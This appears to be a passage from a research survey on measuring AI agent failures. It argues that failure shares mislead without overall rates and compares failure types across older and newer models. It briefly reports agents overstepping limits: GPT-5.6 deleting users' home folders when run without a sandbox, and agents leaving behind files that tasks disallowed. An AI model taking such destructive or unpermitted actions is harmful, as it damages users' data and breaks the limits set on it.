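A count of complaints can't be turned into a failure rate without the number of successful runs. Mittal and colleagues' collection includes 1,989 failure posts from the Claude community on Reddit, about 4.4% of that community's posts in the collection. The share is about 1.2% for LocalLLaMA, a community for people who run models on their own computers. The two communities discuss different things, and nobody knows how many tasks their members delegated, so these figures don't show that Claude's agents fail nearly four times as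 often.

Trends in shares have the same weakness. On Reddit, the share of failures in following instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% over 18 months. In Tang and colleagues' sessions, the share of broken constraints rose over much of the same period. Both can be true because each share depends on what else people complained about. The total number of cases per user message fell in Tang and colleagues' data, so broken constraints may have become rarer even as their share grew.

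Session logs make it possible to calculate a failure rate, but the rate depends on what counts as a failure. In command-line sessions, Tang and colleagues found about one failure case for every 20 user messages. Baumann and colleagues, whose data partly overlap with theirs, found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Baumann and colleagues counted each correction, while Tang and colleagues could combine several corrections into one case and discarded cases with weak evidence. Users who push back often can still get good results. A judge model scored 87.5% of Baumann and colleagues' sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success.

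Users don't always object when something goes wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analyzed 100,000 chatbot conversations and estimated that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of failures. These were chats, not agent runs, but a developer can also undo a bad edit without comment. Some sessions may also never reach a public log. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if another 20% of all sessions had been abandoned and deserved a score of zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

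Companies have far more complete records. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. A model judged that users with little knowledge of the task achieved at least partial success in 77% of sessions, compared with 91–92% for those with intermediate knowledge or more. The study doesn't sort the failures into types, and Anthropic could not observe whether people later used the work. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) draws on traces from 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions, but it covers the load on computer systems, not the agents' mistakes.

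Even large collections may lack the information needed to calculate a failure rate for each kind of task. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) examined several coding-agent systems and found that, by default, none recorded the task type, whether the user accepted the result, and an identifier linking sessions across tools.

Most public complaints don't include an execution trace, so readers can't check what caused the problem. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. OpenAI's investigation found that this mostly happened when people gave the agent full access without a sandbox, a barrier that limits what it can change. The model tried to change HOME, the setting that gives the location of a user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. Someone with only the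 complaint might have labelled the failure "acted without permission" and told the agent to ask before deleting files. That might not have helped, since the agent was apparently trying to delete a temporary folder.

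## How failure types differ between weaker and stronger models

Suppose an older and a newer model attempt the same 100 tasks. The older model fails 80, half by looping and half by reasoning incorrectly. The newer one fails 30, nearly all by reasoning incorrectly.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | 80 | 30 |
| Failed by looping | 40 | 2 |
| Failed by wrong reasoning | 40 | 28 |
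| Failure share of wrong reasoning | 50% | 93% |
| Failure rate of wrong reasoning | 40% | 28% |

A chart of failure shares would make reasoning look like a growing problem, but the newer model reasons wrongly on fewer tasks than the older one. The share rises only because looping falls faster. Many papers publish only shares, but a reader who knows the overall failure rate can convert them:

failure rate of a type = failure share × overall failure rate

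For the newer model's reasoning errors, this gives 0.93 × 30% = 28%.

Rates don't solve every problem, because the tasks a strong model still fails are mostly hard. This table tracks each task from the older model to the newer one, assuming that the newer model solves every task the older one solved.

| Older model's result | Newer model solves it | Newer model loops | Newer model reasons wrongly |
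|---|---|---|---|
| Solved (20 tasks) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Looped (40 tasks) | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| Reasoned wrongly (40 tasks) | 20 | 0 | 20 |

On the 30 tasks that both models fail, the older model looped on 10 and reasoned wrongly on 20, so wrong reasoning already accounted for 67% of its failures there. Part of the rise from 50% to 93% therefore comes from which tasks remain unsolved, not from any change in how the model fails.

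The rates also hide some progress. The newer model solves 20 of the 40 tasks that the older model failed through wrong reasoning. The number of wrong-reasoning failures falls by only 12, to 28, because on eight other tasks the newer model escapes the older model's loop and gets far enough to make a reasoning error. Researchers can make this table whenever they have each model's result on each task.

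### GPT-4 and o1

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) made an early comparison at METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they read 31 failed runs of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 failed runs of o1, and gave each run one label.

| Failure type | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
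| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The drop in repeated actions is unlikely to be chance. If failed runs of both models were equally likely to get this label, a difference this large would occur about once in 400 samples (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.002). The difference remains convincing after allowing for the comparison of five categories. The increase in giving up is less certain (p ≈ 0.07).

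These percentages are shares of failed runs, so converting them to rates across all runs would require each model's overall failure rate on the sampled tasks. The share of repeated actions fell from 39% for GPT-4 to 6% for o1. Since o1 also solved more tasks, the rate of these failures must have fallen by more than a factor of six. The share of runs that ended too early rose from 26% to 50%, but their rate rose only if o1 failed more than about half as often as GPT-4.

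Kwa and colleagues note that o1's failures came from harder tasks. This could well explain why it gave up more often, but probably not why it repeated actions less, since harder tasks should give an agent more chances to get stuck.

### Omitted calls and wrong calls

More recent studies cover many more runs, and some publish enough data to calculate rates. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios, such as managing a calendar or answering a customer. A judge model compared each agent's tool calls with a reference sequence and sorted the errors into five types. Naik and colleagues conclude that stronger models' errors are mostly omitted calls, while weaker models more often choose the wrong tool or repeat a call.

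The table shows their results averaged over three agent frameworks. Each estimated rate is the share multiplied by the percentage of scenarios in which the agent's tool calls were wrong.

| Model | Scenarios with wrong tool calls | Omitted calls: share | Omitted calls: rate | Wrong or repeated calls: share | Wrong or repeated calls: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 47% | 8% | 36% | 6% |
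| Gemini-3-Pro | 20% | 53% | 11% | 33% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 21% | 57% | 12% | 35% | 7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 24% | 39% | 9% | 44% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% | 55% | 13% | 36% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27% | 37% | 10% | 55% | 15% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 omits calls about as often as Gemini-3-Pro, although omissions make up a much smaller share of its failures. The stronger models mainly make fewer wrong and repeated calls, so omissions can make up a larger share of their failures without becoming more common.

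GPT-OSS-120B is an exception to the division between strong and weak models. It has one of the lowest scores, but its failures are spread across the types in nearly the same proportions as GPT-5.2 Pro's. OpenAI made both models, so similar training may explain the resemblance better than strength does.

Calls in the wrong order are rare for every model, at about 1% of scenarios or less. Naik and colleagues overstate this result when they call sequential reasoning "a solved problem". Most of their scenarios need only one to three rounds of calls, so there is little to put in order. Some failures counted as omitted calls could equally be classed as ordering errors, such as booking a meeting without first checking for conflicts. Longer sequences are still difficult. Claude Opus 4.5's overall score falls from 82.3 on scenarios with one round to 51.2 on those with seven.

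### Running out of steps

*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same 1,600 office tasks in seven languages. For example, an agent might have to update a spreadsheet and email a colleague about it. An agent succeeded if it got the right result and left all unrelated files unchanged. Each run was limited to 30 steps.

For the smallest models, the most common type of failure was reaching the step limit. For the stronger models, it was wrong output. Similarly, wrong answers and faulty code dominated the failures of the frontier models that Shi and colleagues studied. Ranaldi and colleagues also report the share of all runs that reached the limit, so rates can be compared.

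| Model | Failed tasks | Reached the step limit | Failed without reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 51% | 10% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 17% | 34% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 52% | 19% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 17% | 44% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 65% | 25% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 34% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 52% | 36% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 88% | 55% | 33% |
| EuroLLM-9B | 89% | 58% | 31% |

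The last column is the first minus the second, calculated before rounding and on the assumption that every run that reached the limit failed. If a few of those runs succeeded, the true figures would be slightly higher.

Failures within the limit range from 31% to 44% of tasks, with no clear relation to the model's strength. EuroLLM-9B, the weakest model, has the lowest rate because more than half of its runs end before it declares the task finished, not because it is more careful. If it did finish those runs, many would probably produce wrong output instead, like the eight tasks in the invented comparison.

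A higher step limit would not help much. When Ranaldi and colleagues raised it from 30 to 50, EuroLLM-9B's success rate rose from 10.8% to 11.9% and Gemini-3.1-Pro's from 49.2% to 49.5%. The agents spent most of the extra steps rereading files and making unhelpful edits.

Giving each failed run only one label also hides some of these cases. Step-limit failures make up 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures, or 38% of its tasks, but 58% of its runs reached the limit. Even if all its successful runs reached the limit, at least 8% of its runs reached it, failed and received a different label.

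### More failure modes per run

Failed runs by weaker models also tend to receive more failure labels. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied the MAST labels to 310 traces from IT-Bench, in which agents diagnose faults in large computer systems. They scored the agents by recall, the share of the correct diagnosis that an agent found.

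| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Average recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Failure modes per failed trace | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Traces with loss of conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

Sebin and colleagues describe Gemini-3-Flash's failures as isolated and GPT-OSS-120B's as a cascade, in which a small early mistake leads to many others. The counts fit this description only loosely. Gemini-3-Flash averages 2.6 failure modes, which is more than one isolated failure. Five labels on a GPT-OSS-120B trace don't show that any of the mistakes caused the others, since a model that is bad at several things would also get many labels.

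The number of labels per run also affects failure shares. Suppose a mode appears in half of the failed traces of both Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. It would make up 19% of Gemini-3-Flash's labels (0.5 / 2.6) and 9% of GPT-OSS-120B's (0.5 / 5.3). The mode would seem twice as important for the stronger model, although it is equally common in both.

Some failure labels have little to do with whether a run fails. Step repetition appeared in over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports it in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful traces and 59% of its failed ones. An agent diagnosing a fault often has good reason to check the same measurement twice.

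Incorrect verification is harder to interpret. Sebin and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of failure for all three models, but later list it among the problems from which agents can recover. Both can be true if it is common in successful runs but more common in failed ones. Finding it in a single trace would then be only weak evidence that the run will fail.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

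Repeating a call that has just returned an error usually isn't sensible, though repeating a check often is. When a call fails, the harness normally adds the call and the error message to the model's context, on the assumption that the model will then avoid the call. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this assumption on six small models by comparing how likely each was to write the failed call before and after the failure.

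All six models were given the same preselected failed calls, so task difficulty does not complicate this comparison as it does the others. If each model had been tested on its own mistakes, the larger ones would have had harder cases, because they make fewer easy mistakes.

The middle columns give the probability of the failed call among four candidates: the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The last column shows how often the model would repeat the failed call word for word if it always chose the most likely next token.

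| Model | Parameters | Before the failure | After the failure | Exact repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 14% | 88% | 43% |
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | 12% | 75% | 41% |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 5% | 48% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1% | 60% | 3% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 1% | 30% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1.2 billion | 1% | 25% | 0% |

After a call failed, every model became more likely to make the same call again. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral one that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. The increase was still 83% as large. The models were mostly copying text from their context, and the error message had too little effect to prevent this.

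Larger SmolLM2 models repeated the exact same call less often, but no other family in the table has more than one size. Training seems to matter at least as much as size. Qwen3 never repeated a call exactly, while the largest SmolLM2 model did so in 27% of cases despite having almost three times as many parameters.

A line fitted through the six models predicts that the effect will disappear at about 38 billion parameters. Gumaan gives this figure mainly to warn against relying on it, because leaving out one model moves it to between 20 and 79 billion, depending on which model is left out. All six models are also far smaller than most of those in the other studies.

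Changing the harness can change how often the same model repeats failed actions. Gumaan let the Qwen2.5 model attempt 24 tasks freely and counted how many of its failed actions repeated an earlier failed one.

| What the harness did after a failed call | Failed actions that were repeats |
|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 31% |
| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 16% |
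| Kept the call but blocked the model from writing it again | 8% |
| Deleted the call and the error message | 80% |

Deleting the failure made repetition much worse, because the model then received exactly the text that had led to the failed call and wrote the call again. The fall to 16% could be due to chance, but the other two changes are too large for that. Repetition was common and fixable in these runs, but none of the three interventions increased the number of solved tasks.

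Repeating a failed call can be the right decision. In *ScrambleToolBench*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) hid the names of all the tools, so agents had to discover what each one did by trying it. In one version of the test, 15% of valid calls failed at random with a timeout message, and the best response was to try again. Claude Sonnet 5 retried immediately after 72% of these timeouts, while GPT-OSS 20B, one of the weakest models, never did. A judge that counted every repeated failed action as a mistake would have penalized the stronger model for these correct retries.

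### Giving up or carrying on

The same benchmark shows how weaker and stronger models behave when they can't solve a task. Each episode has five tasks, and the agent gets up to 100 steps per task. An agent can fail by using up its steps or by ending the episode early. The table covers seven of the 15 models and averages completed episodes over the five versions of the test that hide the tool names.

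| Model | Completed episodes | Failures by quitting | Failures by running out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 26% | 46.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% |

A model's style has a large influence on how it fails, even among models of similar strength. The three strongest models complete about the same number of episodes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro quits in over a third of its failures and Gemini 3.5 Flash quits in none. On the basic version of the test, Qwen 3.6 27B solves an average of 4.0 of the five tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro solves 3.8. Qwen quits in about half of its failed episodes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro quits in all of them.

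How often a model gives up also seems to depend on its strength. The eight models missing from the table are all weak on this benchmark, and each quits in about 85% or more of its failures. The newer Claude and Gemini models also persist more than the older ones. METR found the opposite, with the stronger model giving up more often, so giving up doesn't simply increase or decrease as models improve.

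When the shares are converted to approximate rates, quitting fell from about 32% of episodes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1% for Sonnet 5. Running out of steps fell less, from about 31% to 25%, so it now accounts for nearly all of Sonnet 5's failures.

Toh and colleagues also gave some agents a memory for notes about the tools. This change to the harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate from 37% to 51% of episodes, but it also raised the share of episodes in which the model quit from 32% to about 41%.

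### Size, training and generation

A "stronger" model can be larger, newer or trained differently, and most comparisons mix all three. METR compared an older general model with a newer one that OpenAI had trained to reason at length. The IT-Bench comparison uses models from three companies. Neither comparison can show which difference changed the failures.

Comparing models from one family comes closer to isolating the effect of size, although a developer may also train the smaller versions differently. The WorldBench results include Qwen-3 with 32 billion and 4 billion parameters. The smaller model reached the step limit in 55% of runs, compared with 19% for the larger one, and wrote 4.8 malformed actions per task, compared with 0.75. Both failed about 33% of tasks without reaching the limit, so the larger model's net advantage on these tasks came entirely from reaching it less often.

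OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, which belong to different generations, show another pattern. Both reached the step limit in 17% of runs, but failures within the limit fell from 44% with GPT-4o to 34% with GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so this comparison can't separate the effects of size and training. It does show that better models can reduce different types of failure, depending on what made them better.

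Chowdhury and colleagues also used traces from several sizes of one model family, Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters), alongside GPT-5.4 Mini, DeepSeek-R1 and other larger models. They found that some failure patterns recur across benchmarks and model families, but a pattern that recurs in every model can still become much rarer with size. *CritICL* (2026) reports that the ranking of failure modes is more similar within a family than across families.

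In *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini in the same two harnesses and labelled 435 failures by hand. The agents read a bug report and write a test that should fail on the faulty program and pass once the bug is fixed. With the newer model, mechanical failures such as missing tests and wrong file paths fell, while misunderstandings of what the bug report required rose.

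This resembles the invented example of looping and reasoning, and it has the same two possible explanations. GPT-5-mini may misunderstand reports more often, or it may produce a working test in cases where GPT-4o-mini did not. In one of the harnesses, GPT-4o-mini also produced fewer tests for the benchmark to evaluate, and Filippelli and colleagues point out that this may have left it with fewer labelled failures than GPT-5-mini. The count may therefore omit some of GPT-4o-mini's most basic failures and understate how much GPT-5-mini improved.

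Checkpoints within a task can show whether a newer model fails later than an older one. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) used them to follow agents through long computer-security tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed before it could observe the state of the system it was working on, and a controlled test suggested that it had trouble working out how to communicate with that system. Gemini 3.7 usually reached this checkpoint but often failed afterwards.

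Reaching the checkpoint also predicted finishing less reliably for the newer model, which may be another effect of selection. If the older model reached the checkpoint only in its best runs, those runs were likely to go well afterward. The newer model also reaches it in ordinary runs, so comparing the two models only after the checkpoint could make the newer one look worse at the later stages, even if it had improved at every stage.

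Another way to deal with task difficulty is to test whether an agent repeats a mistake on new tasks. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this with 22 combinations of model and harness, including recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. After each failure, a language model proposes what triggered the mistake and builds "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger but change details such as the subject, data or file format. The same agent then attempts these tasks.

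Suppose an agent analyses a table correctly but never saves the report. A sibling task might require it to query a database and save the result in another format. The method needs at least three sibling tasks to classify the mistake. It treats the mistake as a habit of the agent if it recurs in at least two thirds of them, and as specific to the original task if it never recurs. The invented revenue agent could be given new files whose units appear only at the end of a long README. Repeated errors about units would suggest a weakness in the agent or its harness, while a single error might be bad luck.

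Huang and colleagues collected 1,244 failures and grouped them into 536 descriptions. Among pairs of related configurations, 44.4% shared failure modes, compared with 14.4% of other pairs. In one group, agents kept planning a necessary tool call but never made it. That group includes both GLM-5 and its successor GLM-5.2, so at least this failure persisted in a newer release. In another group, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano left behind files that the task did not allow.

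These counts can't show which failures are more common in stronger models. For each agent, the search starts from tasks that agent has already failed and looks for more failures, so a strong agent gets a different and probably harder set of tasks than a weak one. Running every agent on every sibling task would remove this difference. Researchers could then compare how often an old and a new model make the same mistake.

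## Whether failure distributions predict what better models will fix

Some failures may disappear with the next model, while others may need a different harness or a new design. Predicting which is which would save a lot of work for a developer deciding what to repair today, but comparisons between older and newer models only describe changes that have already happened.

### What a prediction has to state

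A real prediction would use the failures of today's models to state how often a later model will fail in each way on the same tasks, before anyone has run that model. The later runs would have to use the same harness, definitions and judge, and the forecast should give the rate of each failure instead of its share of all failures.

In the earlier invented comparison of two models on 100 tasks, a forecaster who had never read a trace could still assume either that nothing changes or that every failure type shrinks by the same factor. The second rule requires a guess at the newer model's total number of failures, and the table assumes that this guess is exactly right.

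| Failure type | Older model | Forecast: no change | Forecast: equal shrinkage | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looping | 40 | 40 | 15 | 2 |
| Wrong reasoning | 40 | 40 | 15 | 28 |
| Total | 80 | 80 | 30 | 30 |

Even with the correct total, the equal-shrinkage prediction is off by 13 tasks for each failure type. A prediction based on the older model's traces would have to be more accurate than that to show that the traces contain information about what a better model will fix.

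The result is much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Perhaps looping fell because developers can train it away, and wrong reasoning remained because it reflects a deeper limit. But if looping had remained instead, someone could have said that training improves reasoning and that loops come from the harness. METR's finding that repeated actions fell sharply between GPT-4 and o1 is solid, but it came from reading both models' runs, so it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the drop by looking only at GPT-4's failures.

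### Small and large models of one family

*CritICL* tests whether small models make the same kinds of mistake as larger ones. Its models answer mathematics questions in a single response, without tools, so they aren't agents. GPT-4o-mini gave each wrong answer up to five error labels, such as misinterpreting the problem or skipping a logical step. The researchers pooled the labels for the wrong answers from three small Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and compared them with the labels for the 72-billion-parameter version. They made the same comparison between three small Llama models and one with 70 billion parameters.

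Their main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It ranks the failure types from most to least common for each model and takes the difference d between each type's two positions. With n types and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means the failure types are in the same order for both models, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. If two neighbours swap places in a list of five types, ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

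The correlation between the pooled small models and the large one was 0.91 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama, but only 0.43 to 0.46 across the two families. GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer, and a judge that overuses certain labels will make any two models look alike. If that were the main reason for the high correlations within each family, the correlations across families should have been almost as high.

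A stable ranking still doesn't show that any failure type persists at the same rate. In this invented example, ρ is exactly 1.

| Failure type | Weaker model's rate | Stronger model's rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 8% | 73% |
| B | 20% | 7% | 65% |
| C | 15% | 6% | 60% |
| D | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| E | 5% | 4% | 20% |

Type A improved the most, even though it is the most common failure type in both models. Type E hardly changed.

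*CritICL* also compares the shares of each failure type using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. The distance was 0.041 for Qwen and 0.047 for Llama, so the shares were apparently close. If the shares stay nearly the same while total failures fall, every type shrinks at about the same rate. Predicting equal shrinkage would work well for these models, but it wouldn't help a developer decide which failures to leave for the next model to fix. The mix can change much more in agents, as METR found with repeated actions.

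A further experiment shows that the small models' failures do hold useful information about the large one. The researchers showed the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model some of the small models' mistakes, each with a critique, chosen to match the family's most common failure types. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 84.0%, compared with 80.5% when it saw ordinary worked examples. When the researchers shuffled the failure labels so that the critiques no longer matched them, accuracy was 81.6%, so most of the gain depended on having the right labels.

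All of these comparisons are across model sizes, not generations. In the Llama comparison, the large model (version 3.1) is even slightly older than two of the small ones (version 3.2).

### Types learned from other models

Another approach is to learn failure types from a group of models and apply them to a model outside it. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) sorts tasks mainly by which models fail them, without labelling the mistakes. If the same models fail a chemistry question and a coding exercise, the two tasks are likely to fall into the same category.

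The main test used 18 models and 2,664 single-turn tasks, so it did not involve agents. Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed. For each of the 18 models, Saban built the groups from the other 17 and then ran that model on a small sample of tasks. Saban used the sample to estimate which groups the model was worst at, then compared this ranking with the one based on all the model's results.

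The measure was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

| Tasks sampled | τ using the failure groups | τ using a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

A τ of 0.33 means about two thirds of the pairs are in the right order, and 0.82 means about nine in ten. The groups help most with a sample of 50 tasks. With 500, a random sample is almost as good as the groups, and three other sampling methods are better.

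This measures a model's weaknesses efficiently, but it doesn't predict them, because somebody has to run the model first. A second test comes closer to prediction. Saban used the results of the most similar other model to predict which groups the left-out model would mostly fail. Given one group that the model mostly failed and one that it didn't, this method rated the first as higher risk 88% of the time, compared with 74% for a majority vote of the other models and 50% for guessing.

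However, the left-out models were about as capable as the rest, and Saban makes no claim about much stronger ones. The test set is also a poor guide to what stronger models would fix. All four leading models failed 836 of the 1,253 tasks, and faulty grading seems a likelier explanation for many of these failures than a lack of ability. The failures include 453 of 500 tasks from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, although all four models solved 135 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a similar benchmark. Another 356 come from 500 multiple-choice questions in MMLU. If the grading was faulty, it made the predictions easier, because any model graded the same way would appear to fail those tasks, however capable it was.

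Saban also grouped multi-turn conversations and attacks on coding agents, but reports no predictions for left-out models there.

### Model or system design

Cemri and colleagues make the broader conjecture that better models will be "insufficient to address the full MAST", because many of the failures come from how people design the system. They support this with their ChatDev experiments and a comparison to human organisations, in which skilled people can still fail badly if the structure is flawed.

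The conjecture is modest if taken literally, since it would hold even if only one of the 14 failure modes remained. It is also consistent with better models fixing many failures. Cemri and colleagues think that agents that withhold information or ignore each other need a better sense of what other agents know, and that developers may have to train models for this.

Their data show that a different model can reduce the failures they attribute to design. On programming tasks in MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer failures under "system design issues" than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Changing the system had a larger effect. MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two MAST categories, though more in the third, task verification. These comparisons use models available at about the same time, so they can't show what a later generation would fix. Running an unmodified ChatDev with a much newer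 model on the same tasks would test the conjecture directly.

Shi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that the model matters far more than the software around it (the harness). They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, with each model in its maker's own harness and in Terminus-2. They estimated how much each model and each harness added to the score, allowing for differences in benchmark difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimates for the best and worst models were 0.451 apart, 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses.

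That ratio depends on which models and harnesses they chose. The models ranged from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, while all four harnesses were capable, general-purpose products. Adding a poor harness or dropping the weakest models would have reduced the ratio. Among the strongest models, the choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. On Shi and colleagues' own benchmark of 82 hard tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 28.0% in its maker's harness and 19.5% in Terminus-2, a drop of 8.5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20.7% in its maker's harness, 7.3 points below GPT-5.5 in its own.

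The ratio also describes scores, not failure types. Shi and colleagues allow a rough comparison for one type, running out of time without an answer, on the same 82 tasks. The six weaker models did this in 36.7% of runs and the three strongest in 18.7%, a gap of 18 percentage points. Using Claude Code or another native harness instead of Terminus-2 reduced these timeouts by 16 points, from 42% to 26%. For this failure type, the harness mattered nearly as much as the difference between weak and strong models.

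Cemri and colleagues' conjecture is therefore compatible with the 5.2 ratio. They studied teams of agents, mostly running on models from 2024 and early 2025, and asked which failures would remain. Shi and colleagues studied newer models, mostly as single agents, and asked what explains the differences in their scores. A better model might solve most of the tasks a team of agents now fails, and the remaining failures might still come mostly from the team's design.

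Both studies mainly compare systems at one date, but Shi and colleagues also track the best published score over time on many of their benchmarks. On 13 of the 54, the leading models now exceed 90%, so failures of all types combined account for less than 10% of the score for the best systems. Harnesses also improved over the same period, so better models may not account for all of the gains.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning is too short-sighted to plan

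Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that one kind of failure will persist for structural reasons. They say an agent that reasons step by step follows a "greedy policy", picking whichever action looks best now without working out where it leads. Suppose an agent looking for a file can open a folder called "reports", which is a dead end, or one called "misc", which contains the file. If the agent scores each folder by its name, it will choose "reports" every time.

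They prove that for any scoring rule that prefers one action to another, there is an environment where the preferred action leads to no reward and the other leads to an arbitrarily large one. Keeping several promising paths open doesn't solve the problem, because the environment can contain enough high-scoring dead ends to displace the right path. Looking one step ahead does solve it in some environments where every purely local rule fails.

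The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that future models will plan badly, because it fixes the scoring rule first and then constructs an environment where that rule fails. A better model can have a better rule, and if that rule already accounts for where an action is likely to lead, choosing the highest-scoring action is good planning. A model can also write out the consequences of each option before choosing. The same kind of worst-case argument works against looking a fixed number of steps ahead, since the reward can always be placed one step further away.

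The experiments are more informative. Wang and colleagues had agents answer questions by following links through a database of facts. Some agents chose each link by how promising it looked at that step. Others used FLARE, a planner that simulates possible paths, typically three steps ahead, and chooses the next link based on their outcomes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one set of questions.

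| Model | Step by step | With FLARE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 46.9 | 58.1 | 11.2 |
| Llama 70B | 50.5 | 63.2 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.9 | 69.9 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 73.6 | 15.4 |

Planning helps stronger models at least as much as weaker ones, which supports the claim that a stronger model alone doesn't remove the weakness. In specially constructed traps, agents choosing step by step took the tempting wrong link 55.6% of the time, compared with 17.8% for agents with FLARE.

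But all four models date from 2024, and the study doesn't track change over time. Another result suggests that training can supply much of what the planner adds. On household tasks in a text world, an ordinary step-by-step agent succeeded 61.3% of the time, and an agent with FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without the planner. Wang and colleagues say this agent has partial lookahead. If training can produce lookahead, short-sightedness is a property of certain models and ways of choosing actions, and a better model could remove it.

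### Failures on longer tasks

Another forecast concerns which failures will remain as agents take on longer tasks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team, covers more than 3,100 traces of agents using GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. The agents used websites, ran operating-system commands, queried databases and controlled simulated robots. The researchers lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several short tasks.

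Success fell sharply once tasks passed a certain length, which was shorter for web tasks than for database and operating system tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks lengthen, and that larger models alone are unlikely to fix them.

A sharp fall can happen without any change in the kinds of failure. Suppose each step has the same chance of an error that ruins the run, however long the task is.

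| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |

The success rate falls sharply in both rows, although the mix of errors stays the same. Halving the error rate lets the agent complete tasks about twice as long with the same chance of success. In this simple case, a better model would fix the problem at any given task length, but the problem would reappear on longer tasks.

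To show that the mix of failures shifts with task length, the researchers would need to report short and long tasks separately, but their main chart divides failures by domain. There, memory limits, forgotten instructions and false assumptions together make up 27.5% of failures, so memory problems alone can't be the majority. Some shift with length is also built into the definitions. For example, an agent has a "memory limitation" when its history no longer fits in its context, which can hardly happen on a short task.

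The labels also warrant some caution, because two experts reached a κ of only 0.61 on 40 traces, although the judge reached 0.84 with one annotator. Like the planning study, this one compares models at a single date. It usefully varies task length, but it includes no newer generation of models, so it can't show whether planning and memory failures persist as models improve.

### Reliability since 2024

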